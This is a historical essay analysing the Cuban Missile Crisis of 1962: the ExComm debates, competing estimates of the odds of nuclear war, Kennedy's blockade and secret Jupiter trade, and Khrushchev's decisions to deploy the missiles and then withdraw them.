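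Kennedy gave no odds of a nuclear exchange on the tapes, but he spoke about the danger several times. On 18 October he expected Khrushchev to answer an attack on the missile sites by seizing West Berlin. In the official transcript in *The Presidential Recordings* (ed. Naftali and Zelikow, 2001), the group then reasoned that the American troops in the city would fight and the Soviets would overrun them. When Robert Kennedy asked what the United States would do then, Taylor replied that it would go to general war. "You mean nuclear exchange?" the president asked. Taylor said, "Guess you have to." Rusk thought the United States would have to start with at least tactical nuclear weapons.

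A little later Kennedy said the question was which action "lessens the chances of a nuclear exchange, which obviously is the final failure", while keeping some solidarity with the allies. In History News Network's *October 18, 1962*, the historian Sheldon Stern hears Taylor speak of general war "assuming we have time for it", where the official transcript has "if it's in the interest of ours". The recordings are too poor to support arguments about single words, but both versions include the question about a nuclear exchange and Taylor's answer.

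On 18 October Kennedy thought a Soviet move on Berlin was likely if he bombed Cuba, and he could see how that move might lead to nuclear war. He still considered an attack, and in the same meeting he sketched a plan to announce the missiles on Friday and bomb them on Saturday. He was not very worried about the Soviet bombers in Cuba, because he thought that if they had atomic bombs "they can get a couple of them over on us anyway".

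On 22 October, a few hours before his speech, Kennedy told congressional leaders that invading Cuba meant taking a chance that the missiles ready to fire would not be fired. He called it "one hell of a gamble", according to the History News Network, and added that the government was preparing to take it anyway. The risk he described was that an invasion, which he had not ordered, would lead to a nuclear missile being fired at the United States. He was also defending the blockade, which Senator Richard Russell of Georgia thought was too weak, and he needed the other leaders to see why he had not chosen something stronger.

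On 27 October, which many of the advisers later remembered as the worst day, the recorded discussion dealt much less with nuclear war than the meetings of 16 October had. Kennedy worried about how to explain "hostile military action in Cuba" when Khrushchev had publicly offered an exchange that most people would find reasonable. He also doubted that Khrushchev would retreat from the offer. Welch and Blight found only one passage in which anyone speculated about how a clash might grow into a major war with the Soviet Union, and no discussion of whether to use the American nuclear war plan. They conclude that Kennedy and his closest advisers were highly confident of avoiding a serious clash, and put the odds that the Americans would have gone to war at "next to zero".

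That conclusion goes too far, because the recorded meetings show only part of Kennedy's thinking. He kept some of his most important steps that day from most of the ExComm. A president may also stop talking about nuclear war because he has already decided to do a great deal to avoid it. According to *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir, the brothers expected "a military confrontation by Tuesday and possibly tomorrow" after the meeting with Dobrynin. That is weak evidence too, since Stern argues in the History News Network that the tapes show the memoir is unreliable about the ExComm's meetings. But Welch and Blight raise a real difficulty for the "one out of three" figure. Much of the chance of war depended on what Kennedy would do next, and if he already knew that he would trade missiles before he would bomb, his own estimate of the odds should have been fairly low.

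Kennedy's odds are most naturally read as the chance of a war with the Soviet Union, with some allowance for moves he might have had to make. He left no figure for how likely such a war was to turn nuclear. If he thought one war in two would, his chance of nuclear war was between 17 and 25 per cent, and if he thought one in ten would, it was between 3 and 5 per cent. His odds would match Bundy's 1 per cent only if he thought that just one war in 33 to 50 would turn nuclear, and he can hardly have believed that after hearing Taylor and Rusk talk about Berlin. The two men were estimating different events, which explains some of the gap between their figures but probably not all of it.

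### Why people with the same intelligence disagreed

Dillon, Nitze and Taylor all drew confidence from American nuclear superiority. According to The American Prospect, American intelligence had found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place by late 1961, all on low alert at a test site, while the United States had 185. Welch and Blight report that only these three men said afterwards that the Soviets would not have responded militarily to an attack on Cuba, largely because they were so far behind in nuclear weapons. Nitze never changed his mind, and said in later years that the United States had been "too weak" in the crisis and should have pushed harder.

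The same numbers did not reassure McNamara. He thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack but could not destroy the Soviet nuclear force in a first strike, and he said on 16 October that the missiles in Cuba had not changed the balance at all. Even in Cuba, with 1,080 sorties planned for the first day, Sweeney could not rule out that one or two missiles would survive and be fired. McNamara asks what responsible president would have accepted the risk of a single nuclear warhead exploding over an American city.

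McNamara's argument was the stronger one. American superiority is a good reason to think Khrushchev would not choose a nuclear war, because he stood to lose far more in one. But it offers little protection against a war that nobody chooses. Once fighting starts, it may even add to the danger, because a side that expects to lose its few missiles in the first attack has a reason to fire them early. Nitze himself had made a similar point in October 1961, when Kennedy asked whether limited nuclear strikes over Berlin could stay limited. Nitze answered that they would greatly increase the Soviet temptation to strike the United States first, and he concluded that the Americans should consider striking first themselves.

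Bundy's estimate was low for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, he thought the risk was greater than at any other time but still fairly small, because Kennedy and Khrushchev were both painfully aware of what a nuclear exchange would do. His view did not fundamentally change after a conference in Moscow revealed how few strategic missiles the Soviets had had. He disliked counting bombs as if they were battleships. If Bundy was right, the chance of nuclear war would have been small even with equal arsenals, as long as the two leaders stayed sensible and kept control of their forces.

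The advisers disagreed about how sensible Khrushchev was. On 18 October John McCone, the director of the CIA, predicted that Khrushchev would send his ships straight through a blockade because his prestige was at stake. Thompson, who knew Khrushchev best, thought it "very highly doubtful" that the Soviets would resist one, and the ships did stay clear of the line. On 27 October Kennedy told Thompson that Khrushchev would not take the missiles out of Cuba now that he had made his demand in public. Thompson disagreed, arguing that Khrushchev would settle for being able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion, and he was right again. Kennedy consistently expected the Soviets to be more stubborn than Thompson did, which may partly explain why he put the odds of war so high.

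Thompson was not optimistic about an air strike, though. He said the strongest argument against one was that it would kill Russians, which meant "you are going to end up the whole way". McNamara expected an attack to kill at least several hundred Soviet citizens and thought Khrushchev would have to respond strongly. An adviser could therefore believe, to take invented figures, that the chance of nuclear war was 1 per cent after a blockade and 20 per cent after an air strike. Asked years later how dangerous the crisis had been, he might give either number, or one in between based on how close he thought Kennedy had come to bombing, and none of the well-known estimates specifies a policy.

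Kennedy worried about accidents and loss of control, which account for more of the spread in the estimates. On 22 October he asked Nitze to have the Joint Chiefs send new orders that no commander should fire a nuclear missile without presidential authority. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he feared that officers in Turkey, with Soviet missiles on the way, might launch their Jupiters at the Soviet Union. Nitze thought the reminder was unnecessary because the chain of command was already clear. Kennedy would not "accept the Chiefs' word on that one" and, after Nitze objected again, told him to have the orders repeated. Nitze's confidence depended on the Soviets making a rational calculation, and he seems to have assumed that soldiers on both sides would follow orders.

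McNamara later described 27 October as the day when events slipped out of control, and his main examples were the two U-2 incidents, one over Cuba and one over Siberia. He sounds calmer on the tape. A few minutes after hearing that the U-2 over Cuba had been shot down, he said, "I think we can forget the U-2 for the moment." He also proposed attacking the anti-aircraft site responsible the next day, which could have killed Soviet soldiers. So McNamara may have given accidents much more weight in hindsight than he did at the time. Kennedy seems to have taken them seriously throughout. Sorensen told an audience at the JFK Library in 2007 that Kennedy had read to his advisers from *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began, and said he did not want the same thing to happen again. Sorensen also recalled that, when news arrived of the plane over Siberia, Kennedy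 said there was always someone who did not get the message.

Even an adviser who took accidents seriously in 1962 could consider only those he could imagine, and no member of the ExComm knew that Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons. Ellsberg thinks the danger on 27 October was greater than Nitze's estimate of one in ten, for reasons that no American learned until decades later.

Bundy and Sorensen also disagreed about what would have happened after the first nuclear explosion. Bundy doubted that both sides would have turned to their full war plans after a limited exchange, because ending the war would have become enormously important to each. Sorensen described an "escalator" from tactical to strategic weapons that would have continued until nothing was left of either country.

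### Bundy's argument that a small risk can be too large

Bundy put the chance of nuclear war at one in a hundred at most, but he argues in *Danger and Survival* that even a very small risk of a catastrophe this large can be far too high.

The arithmetic supports him. If a full nuclear exchange would have killed the 200 million Americans and Russians in Allison's account, a 1 per cent chance of one meant an expected loss of two million lives, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance meant 200,000. Halving Bundy's 1 per cent risk would have saved about a million lives in expectation, enough to justify considerable diplomatic embarrassment.

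The difference between Bundy and Dillon could therefore matter more for policy than the much larger numerical gap between Bundy and Kennedy. If Dillon meant literally that there was no risk of a nuclear exchange, he had no reason under the break-even rule to make any concession to avoid one. At Bundy's 1 per cent, a small concession that removed most of the risk was well worth making. Kennedy's higher odds affected the decision only if the concession was major.

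On 27 October Bundy also warned Kennedy that if the United States accepted Khrushchev's public offer to trade missiles, its position would "come apart very fast". He said the rest of NATO would conclude that Washington was trying to sell its allies for its own interests. He called that view irrational, but "a terribly powerful fact".

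## October 1962: what Kennedy gave up to lower the risk

On 16 October, Kennedy wanted to bomb the missile sites after seeing the first photographs of them. "We're going to take out those missiles," he told his advisers (Kornbluh 2022, *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson*). By the evening of 27 October, he was offering to remove American missiles from Turkey if the deal stayed secret. In between, he made several smaller choices that gave up something, if only time, to keep the two sides from shooting.

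### From an air strike to a blockade

Early in the crisis, according to a memorandum published by the State Department, Kennedy's advisers saw three main options: live with the missiles, blockade Cuba or attack. There was a reasonable case for living with them, because Western Europe and Turkey had been within range of Soviet missiles for years. Kennedy saw this, and *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Bernstein, 2012) quotes him as saying on 16 October, "Last month I should have said we don't care." But he had warned Moscow publicly, and he said that if the Soviets went ahead and "we do nothing, then I think our risks increase".

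Bernstein also points out that Kennedy, Bundy and McNamara agreed that the missiles did not realistically increase the military threat. Kennedy thought doing nothing was dangerous mostly because of his own warning. If he did not enforce it, Khrushchev might push harder elsewhere, probably in Berlin.

Kennedy did not try private diplomacy first, although two experienced diplomats wanted him to. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wrote on 17 October that Kennedy should have made it clear that missile bases anywhere were "negotiable before we start anything". The next day Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued that private diplomacy was much safer than a public confrontation and that Kennedy could still turn to other measures if diplomacy failed.

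Kennedy gave up the air strike, it seems mainly because he feared what would follow. General Sweeney could not promise to destroy every missile, and Thompson had warned that an attack would kill Russians. A blockade could begin without killing anyone, and it left Khrushchev to decide whether to fight. But Kennedy lost the advantage of surprise, and he had to let work on the sites continue because a blockade had no effect on missiles already in Cuba.

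### Ships and aircraft

Kennedy was in no hurry to stop Soviet ships once the blockade took effect. By 25 October most had turned away and apparently only tankers were still coming, according to an intelligence note in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*. The Americans challenged one tanker, the *Bucharest*, and let it through after it replied that it was carrying petroleum products. Oil was not yet on the list of prohibited goods, so letting the ship through avoided a clash and conceded little.

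On 27 October another Soviet ship, the *Grozny*, was approaching the quarantine line. McNamara worried that ignoring it while also halting reconnaissance flights would make the United States look weak. Kennedy told Stevenson to alert U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, and remind him that the Soviets had said their ships would stay away (State Department, *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27*, 1962). He left the decision on whether to intercept the ship until the next day.

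Kennedy was also cautious about a plan to photograph the missile sites at night by the light of flares. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson feared that "some crazy Russian captain" might mistake the flares for an attack and pull a trigger. Kennedy put off the decision, and the mission never flew, as the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) notes.

Major Anderson's death that day was harder to leave unanswered. The administration had already said it would act against any interference with its flights. Alexis Johnson pointed out that an undisciplined Cuban crew might fire an anti-aircraft gun, but a Russian crew firing a missile was no accident. McNamara wanted to destroy the site at dawn, and for a while Kennedy seemed to agree, asking only whether to announce the reprisal beforehand. By 9 p.m. he had changed his mind. In the transcripts edited by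 Bundy and Blight, he says he wants to "keep tomorrow clean" and wait for an answer from Moscow.

Sorensen remembered this forty years later as pure caution. In the JFK Library's podcast episode *Black Saturday*, he describes Kennedy telling the Chiefs "not so fast" and wanting to find out who had authorised the shot. Kennedy gave another reason on the tape: he saw little use in shooting at single guns and did not want to "half do it". If the Cubans or Soviets fired again on Sunday and Moscow had not replied, he was inclined to attack all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday. The same evening he called up 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 personnel, for a possible invasion. He was therefore postponing a reprisal with a larger one in mind. The delay still mattered, because McNamara later learned that an officer in Cuba had allowed the firing against Khrushchev's orders, so a quick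 reprisal would have punished Khrushchev for something he had not chosen to do.

### The pledge not to invade

Robert Kennedy thought it was easy to give the promise Khrushchev had asked for on 26 October, that the United States would not invade Cuba. "We've always given those assurances," he told the ExComm. Cuba had good reason to doubt them after the Bay of Pigs and a year of secret American sabotage. Bernstein notes that on 16 October the Kennedy brothers had wanted more sabotage.

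The promise also came with conditions. Robert Kennedy recalls in his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) that he told the ambassador it depended on Cuba ending its subversion elsewhere in Latin America, and that the missiles had to leave under United Nations supervision. If President Kennedy had no plan to invade, he gave up little except a threat he might have wanted later. The promise was worth far more to Khrushchev, who could say he had saved Cuba.

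### The argument over the Jupiters

The Jupiter missiles in Turkey were a stranger concession, because hardly anyone in Washington thought they were good weapons. The historian Barton Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis: Trading the Jupiters in Turkey?*, describes fifteen inaccurate, liquid-fuelled missiles that took hours to fire and had a skin so thin that a sniper's bullet could disable one. They were useful only for a first strike, and they invited an attack. Bernstein shows that Kennedy's own administration installed them. In June 1961 an official had advised against cancelling them because, so soon after the Vienna summit, that "might seem a weakness". Bernstein also shows that in August 1962 Kennedy asked only what could be done to get them out, although his aides later claimed that he had ordered their removal before the crisis and that officials had ignored him.

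On 27 October, Kennedy and his advisers argued about the effect of giving up the missiles in Turkey under threat. Bundy said that everyone in the government who dealt with the alliance shared his fear of how the allies would react. Nitze feared that the next demand would be for a NATO without nuclear weapons. Dillon noticed that Khrushchev had complained in his letter about American bases all around the Soviet Union, and said, "That opens up our whole base system." Thompson thought a trade of missiles for missiles, planes for planes and technicians for technicians would leave the Soviets established in Cuba. He also thought Moscow had demanded more because it had started to believe that Washington would make concessions. Turkey would also resist. In a cable quoted in *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, Raymond Hare, the American ambassador there, predicted a "specific and sizeable"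 demand for other arms in return.

Kennedy accepted that trading the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba would hurt NATO, but he thought refusing and then going to war would hurt it more. He said the missiles in Turkey were not militarily useful and that Khrushchev's offer would look like a very fair trade to any "rational man." In his view, the allies were rejecting it without realising that the United States might attack Cuba in two or three days, and that the Soviets might then seize Berlin or strike Turkey. If that happened, he expected the same allies to say the trade had been a good proposition. "We all know how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow," he told Thompson. Later he said he didn't see how "we'll have a very good war" if the record showed that he could have removed the missiles from Cuba by a trade and had invaded instead.

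Kennedy's reasoning is close to the break-even rule. He compared the damage from a concession with the damage from a war it might prevent, while most of his advisers compared the world after a trade with the world as it stood that morning. Their answer to his argument was that he might not have to choose between a public trade and a war. Thompson thought Khrushchev would settle for the pledge alone, and the United States could tighten the blockade if he did not.

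The journalist Michael Dobbs says in the podcast that Kennedy was at one point in a minority of one. Kennedy was more isolated in the morning than later. In the early evening, while Kennedy was out of the room, McNamara told the others that an attack on Cuba would lead to an invasion, a probable Soviet strike on the Jupiters, and a NATO response against Soviet ships or naval bases. He called that "damned dangerous" and proposed disabling the Jupiters before attacking. Lyndon Johnson asked why they did not simply trade the Jupiters if they were willing to give them up. McCone said he would trade them at once. Bundy asked what would be left of NATO, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, replied that "if NATO isn't any better than that, it isn't that good to us".

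### The secret promise and the plan behind it

Kennedy's official reply to Khrushchev accepted the private offer of 26 October. Kennedy himself added an offer to discuss the proposals the Soviets had made public. Stern, writing for the History News Network, calls the popular story that he ignored the second letter a myth.

Kennedy also sent Khrushchev an unwritten message. That evening he and eight advisers met in his office. Rusk suggested telling Khrushchev that, although there could be no deal over the Jupiters, the president was determined to remove them once the crisis was over. Bundy recalled that the others quickly agreed, and agreed to tell nobody else. At 7.45 Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at the Justice Department.

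Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin described the meeting differently. In a cable that night, which the National Security Archive reprints in English, Dobrynin reported asking about Turkey. He wrote that Robert Kennedy answered that if this was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but that the president needed four or five months and could say nothing in public. In his memorandum to Rusk three days later, Robert Kennedy wrote that he had ruled out any "quid pro quo". The next lines, which someone crossed out by hand, mention the same four or five months. In 1989 Sorensen admitted that, when he edited *Thirteen Days* after Robert Kennedy's death, he had removed a very explicit statement that the Jupiter missiles were part of the deal.

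The cable is better evidence than what Robert Kennedy wrote, because an ambassador had good reason to report an American offer accurately, while Kennedy was writing for a file that others might read. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* that Robert Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" on Turkey on 30 October but refused to link it to Cuba. Kennedy also returned a letter from Khrushchev about the understanding because he preferred to deal with it orally. The United States had removed the Jupiters by the end of April 1963.

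Dobrynin also recorded Robert Kennedy's warning that if the Americans bombed the sites, Moscow would "undoubtedly" respond somewhere in Europe, and that millions of Americans and Russians would die in the war that followed. The political scientists Lebow and Stein point out, in a passage the National Security Archive reprints, that this was an odd thing to tell an opponent, because someone who wants his threat believed does not usually explain how much carrying it out would hurt his own side. They take the warning as a sign that the brothers really feared escalation. They may be right, although a frightening picture of events slipping out of control was also a good way to get a fast answer.

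If Khrushchev had refused, Kennedy seems to have had one more concession ready. In 1987 Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had told him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official at Columbia University. In the statement, U Thant would propose that the United States withdraw its missiles from Turkey and the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles from Cuba. Cordier was to give it to U Thant only on a further signal, which never came. The plan would have let Kennedy accept a request from the United Nations, which would have been less embarrassing than giving in to a Soviet demand.

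Rusk told this story 25 years later, when Kennedy and Cordier were dead. Also, preparing a statement did not commit Kennedy to using it. On the tape, Kennedy says he would choose a total blockade over a trade that Turkey and NATO opposed. Blight concludes from the transcripts that Kennedy might have tightened the blockade or traded the missiles but would not have gone to war. Rusk's account fits that judgment, and I think it is likely but not proven.

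### The price of fifteen missiles

To apply the break-even rule to the Jupiters, suppose that a nuclear war would have killed 200 million people, and that Kennedy thought losing the missiles was as bad as losing 10,000 lives. That is a high estimate, since a submarine in the Mediterranean could replace the missiles. Giving them up was then worthwhile if it lowered the chance of nuclear war by at least one in 20,000, or 0.005 percentage points.

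On Bundy's estimate, a fall in the chance of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.995 per cent would have been enough. Kennedy's estimate of one in three was for any war with the Soviet Union, nuclear or not. If one in ten such wars would turn nuclear, the chance of war had to fall by only 0.05 percentage points, from about 33.33 to 33.28 per cent (leaving out deaths in a conventional war). The table includes the same calculation for the case where half of such wars would turn nuclear.

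| Estimate | Chance of nuclear war | Share of that risk the trade had to remove | Rise in later risk that would cancel a complete success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundy, 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 1 point |
| Kennedy, 1 in 3, one war in ten turning nuclear | 3.3% | 0.15% | 3.3 points |
| Kennedy, 1 in 3, one war in two turning nuclear | 16.7% | 0.03% | 16.7 points |

Considered only as weapons, the Jupiters were worth giving up for anyone who saw any risk of nuclear war. The last column shows where the two estimates lead to different policies. If Bundy feared that a public trade would break up NATO and add more than one percentage point to the chance of a later nuclear war, he was right by his own figures to oppose it, even if it ended the present danger completely. Kennedy would have had to expect a much larger rise to oppose it on the same grounds. This may be part of why they disagreed on 27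 October, though Bundy may not have held his later figure at the time.

It also explains why Bundy could oppose the public trade in the afternoon and support the secret promise in the evening. Secrecy prevented most of the damage to the alliance. But Khrushchev still knew that he had gained something by putting missiles in Cuba, so secrecy did much less to ease the worry that he would try again. The condition that Moscow keep quiet at least stopped him from boasting about the gain.

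Keeping the deal secret also did harm. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* quoted an unnamed official as saying that Stevenson had "wanted a Munich", meaning he had wanted to appease Khrushchev as Britain and France had appeased Hitler in 1938. Kornbluh reports that Kennedy saw the passage before publication and let it stand, although he had secretly made much the same trade that the article mocked Stevenson for proposing. Lyndon Johnson never learned of the deal, and Bernstein wonders whether he would have been more flexible in Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy compromised.

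### Starting a blockade at one in three

Kennedy's decision to give up the Jupiter missiles is easier to justify than his announcement of a blockade on 22 October. If he believed that the chance of war was one in three, and even if only one such war in ten turned nuclear, the expected loss was about 6.7 million lives, so the blockade made sense only if the alternatives were worse.

Kennedy's remark that doing nothing would increase "our risks" suggests how the blockade might have been justified. If accepting the missiles would have led to a showdown over Berlin that winter, with more than a one in three chance of war, then the blockade was the safer choice. This is not absurd, since he did expect Khrushchev to move on Berlin, but it attributes a very large effect to missiles that he thought made little military difference. Counting the value of West Berlin itself does not strengthen the case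 much. If Kennedy thought that losing the city without a fight was as bad as a million deaths, then saving it for certain would have justified adding only five percentage points to the chance of war.

Even if doing nothing carried a high risk, that would not explain why Kennedy skipped private talks, because, as Bohlen said, he could have tried them first and imposed the blockade later. During the delay, more missiles would have become ready to fire, the news might have leaked, and Khrushchev could have announced the deployment himself and played for time. But it is hard to believe that avoiding a few days of these problems justified accepting a large part of a one in three chance of war.

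*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), however, models the crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, with brinkmanship on both sides. In such a game, a leader can start by running a small risk and give way if the danger grows. Kennedy could therefore begin the blockade knowing that he might later trade the Jupiters. But if he was counting on that trade, the chance of war when he began was well below one in three. Either he took an enormous gamble with little justification, or he did not hold that estimate when he announced the blockade. The second is more likely, because he gave the figure only after the crisis had ended.

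### Did Kennedy avoid the hard choice?

In *Rationality at the Brink* (1978), the political scientist Jack Snyder offers a psychological explanation for Kennedy's firmness. A leader in a crisis wants to avoid both war and the loss of prestige that comes with giving in, but any policy that helps with one makes the other worse. Snyder argues from cognitive theory that when the facts are ambiguous, people suppress such a conflict by seeing the problem as one in which their goals don't conflict. He thinks Kennedy did this by believing that compromise would lower the risk of war for now but raise it later. Refusing to compromise then seemed to protect both prestige and peace.

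The break-even rule allows for the belief that firmness is also the safest course, and that belief may be true. But it is suspiciously convenient, because a leader who is sure of it never has to ask how much danger he would accept for the sake of prestige. Kennedy's comment of 16 October fits Snyder's description well, and so does his failure to test private diplomacy.

Snyder's theory explains the start of the confrontation better than Kennedy's behaviour on 27 October. Snyder counted the non-invasion pledge as the only element of compromise in the settlement, and thought it "not much of a concession". But Kennedy had also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy's memoir hinted at this, but the promise did not become widely known until the 1980s. The tapes also show that Kennedy openly discussed the conflict Snyder thought he had suppressed. He told his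 advisers that a trade would damage the alliance and that refusing one might lead to war. Secrecy was his way of reducing that conflict, since he could make the concession to Khrushchev while hiding it from everyone whose opinion of American firmness he cared about.

### The charge that politics drove the confrontation

Other critics think the prestige Kennedy was protecting was partly his own. Congressional elections were due in November, and Republicans had spent weeks accusing him of doing nothing about Cuba. Walton (1972) charges in *Cold War and Counterrevolution* that Kennedy "consciously risked nuclear catastrophe" without sufficient reason, and that his admirers are too quick to dismiss politics as a motive. The tapes later gave this view some support. Bernstein notes that McNamara at first saw the missiles as a domestic political threat to the administration rather than a significantly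 greater military one. Snyder's notes mention that Kennedy was certain he would have been impeached if he had not acted.

Fear of impeachment is a poor reason to accept a chance of nuclear war. A president who counts the loss of his office as a reason against a concession is weighing his career against other people's lives, and the rule supports that only if his removal would also harm the country.

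The best reply to the charge that Kennedy sought a confrontation for votes is that he repeatedly chose the less popular course once the crisis had begun. Senator Russell and others wanted stronger action than a blockade. Leaving Anderson's death unanswered, even for a day, was risky for a president whom opponents already called weak, and the Jupiter promise could have ruined him if Moscow had published it. In the debate of 27 October his advisers talked about NATO, not the elections, although politicians do not always mention elections in front of colleagues. None of this rebuts the narrower charge that politics ruled out a quiet approach at the start. McNamara, who defended Kennedy's handling of the crisis for the rest of his life, said in Havana in 2002 that after the September warning the president "politically" had "no choice but to respond forcefully".

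## October 1962: why Khrushchev gambled and why he withdrew

Khrushchev faced no election, but like Kennedy he had made the crisis harder to escape by his actions before it began. In May 1962 he decided to send the missiles, and there is no record of him asking how likely the Americans were to discover them early, or to go to war if they did. By late October he and his colleagues were discussing the chance of an American attack at almost every meeting.

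### The decision of May 1962

On 21 May Khrushchev proposed to the Presidium that the Soviet Union sign a defence treaty with Fidel Castro and station nuclear missiles in Cuba under Soviet command. Vladimir Malin, the party official taking notes, wrote, "Carry this out secretly. Then declare it," and further down, "This will be an offensive policy." His notes, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), take up less than a page and do not mention the danger of war. Malin wrote down only fragments, so someone may have raised the danger without his noting it. The Presidium adopted the plan three days later, according to the archive. Its editors think Khrushchev needed two meetings because some of his colleagues were uneasy.

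*Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) uses Russian files, including some that the defence ministry released in May 2022, to show how little anyone checked the plan afterwards. The military's formal proposal of 24 May covered 60 missiles and about 44,000 troops. Khrushchev wrote "agree" at the top and had fifteen other leaders sign below, so that none of them could disown the operation if it failed. He had evidently considered at least the risk of being blamed for a failure.

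Khrushchev told his colleagues in October that the whole purpose of putting missiles in Cuba had been to deter an American attack on the island. He thought the Bay of Pigs had been a trial run. Radchenko and Zubok add that losing Cuba would have humiliated him in Moscow and helped China to challenge his leadership of the communist world. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey and Italy. Since the Soviet Union had put up with those, he expected the United States to put up with his. His son Sergei similarly writes in American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (2002) that Russians had always lived within range of some enemy's weapons, and that his father assumed Americans would take it as calmly. Sergei was defending his father, but this part of his account is unflattering, because it implies that Khrushchev predicted Kennedy's reaction by imagining his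 own.

The plan depended on keeping the missiles secret until they were ready. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the Soviet missile forces, visited Cuba posing as an agricultural expert and reported that palm trees would hide them. In June, when a military adviser named Aleksei Dementyev began to tell Khrushchev that American U-2s would spot the missiles, Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, kicked him under the table. In July General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, flew over the chosen areas and saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. He and other officers told their superiors, but Radchenko and Zubok think the news never reached Khrushchev. General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, twice asked to move some of the sites, and the general staff in Moscow refused both times.

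The error about the trees could have led Khrushchev to greatly underestimate the chance of war. To use invented figures, if he saw a one in ten chance of early discovery and a one in ten chance that discovery would lead to war, he would have put the chance of war at 1 per cent. But without cover for the missiles, discovery was almost certain, which raises the figure to nearly 10 per cent. Several officers knew enough to make that correction, but Khrushchev did not. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, in its guide to the new documents, quotes Radchenko and Zubok calling the operation a "remarkably poorly thought-through gamble", which is a fair judgment of the planning. It is harder to say what Khrushchev thought the odds of war were, because he left no figure for Cuba like the 5 per cent he had given for Berlin.

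Khrushchev also had a chance to reconsider when Kennedy gave his public warning on 4 September, because no missiles had yet arrived. The first six reached Cuba on 9 September. He could have recalled the ships without publicly backing down, and the warning was good evidence against his assurance to Raúl Castro that summer that Kennedy would do nothing. Instead, on 7 September, he decided to add tactical nuclear weapons to the shipments.

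### The night of 22 October

The Presidium met at ten in the evening, Moscow time, four hours before Kennedy's televised speech. Its members expected him to talk about Cuba but did not know what he would announce. Malinovsky thought the speech was probably an election stunt, and that even if Kennedy declared an invasion, the Americans would need another day to get ready. Khrushchev agreed but was more worried. According to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he said that the Soviet Union had wanted to "intimidate and restrain" the United States, not to start a war. He said "the tragic thing" was that the Americans could attack and the Soviets would respond, which "could escalate into a large-scale war."

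Khrushchev described how a local clash could become a superpower war, but he did not say how likely either was. He thought the Americans might declare a blockade or do nothing. He considered announcing the defence treaty, claiming that the weapons belonged to the Cubans, or using tactical nuclear weapons while holding back the strategic ones. At one point the instructions under discussion would have allowed Pliev's troops to use tactical nuclear weapons against an American airborne landing, but would have required orders from Moscow to fire the missiles that could reach the United States. A year earlier, over Berlin, Khrushchev had argued that neither side would accept defeat without using everything it had. If he still believed that, firing a tactical weapon at the landing force would probably have led to a full nuclear exchange.

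Anastas Mikoyan, a deputy premier who knew Cuba better than his colleagues, objected. He recalled three months later that Malinovsky's draft order told Pliev to resist an attack "with all means". Mikoyan asked whether that included the missiles, which would mean starting a thermonuclear war, and by his account Malinovsky could not answer. Malinovsky then proposed waiting until one in the morning, in case the order gave the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons. Radchenko and Zubok write that the order Pliev finally received barred him from using strategic or tactical nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission.

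Historians have argued about that order since 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, told a conference in Havana that Pliev had been free to use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans landed and he lost contact with Moscow. Gribkov later published a written order to that effect, but Malinovsky had never signed it. Radchenko and Zubok doubt that Pliev had such authority at any time in the crisis. Sergei Khrushchev thinks the troops would have fired the weapons anyway if the alternative was surrender.

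The text of Kennedy's speech reached the Kremlin about an hour before the broadcast. It announced a blockade but no attack, and the Presidium adjourned until ten the next morning. It then recalled the ships that were still far from Cuba, including those carrying the longer-range R-14 missiles, and agreed not to announce the treaty. Thomas Blanton, introducing the notes for the Cold War International History Project (2024), sees Khrushchev "abandoning adventurism almost immediately". The recall avoided a clash at sea and supports Blanton's view, but the *Aleksandrovsk* was a large exception. It was carrying 24 one-megaton warheads and 44 smaller ones for cruise missiles, and was close enough to reach Cuba before the blockade began. That same morning the Presidium told it to make for the nearest port, and the warheads reached Cuba.

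Mikoyan also recalled a dispute that lasted most of the day over four Soviet submarines, each armed with one nuclear torpedo. Malinovsky wanted to send them on to Cuba. Mikoyan thought the Americans would find them in the shallow waters around the island, and he got his way only after the head of the navy agreed.

### Giving up the missiles for a promise

For two days Khrushchev accused the Americans of piracy, but on 25 October he told the Presidium that he might have to dismantle the missiles. "This is not capitulation on our part," he said, according to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. "Because if we fire, they will also fire." He suggested removing the R-12s, the medium-range missiles already in Cuba, if the Americans gave firm guarantees not to attack the island, and everyone agreed.

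In the same speech he said that the United States would not attack Cuba. He still had reason to give up the missiles, because he no longer valued them highly. He said the Soviet Union could strike the United States from its own territory, and he thought an American promise would keep Cuba safe for another two or three years. Under the break-even rule, someone who values the missiles so little should give them up to remove even a very small chance of war. His estimate may also have assumed that he would make the offer. He told his colleagues not to "inflame the situation", and he could have believed that the Americans would hold back if he gave them a way out but might attack if he refused. Or he may have wanted the retreat to look like a free choice. He said that the initiative was in Soviet hands, and a moment later that "we began and got cold feet".

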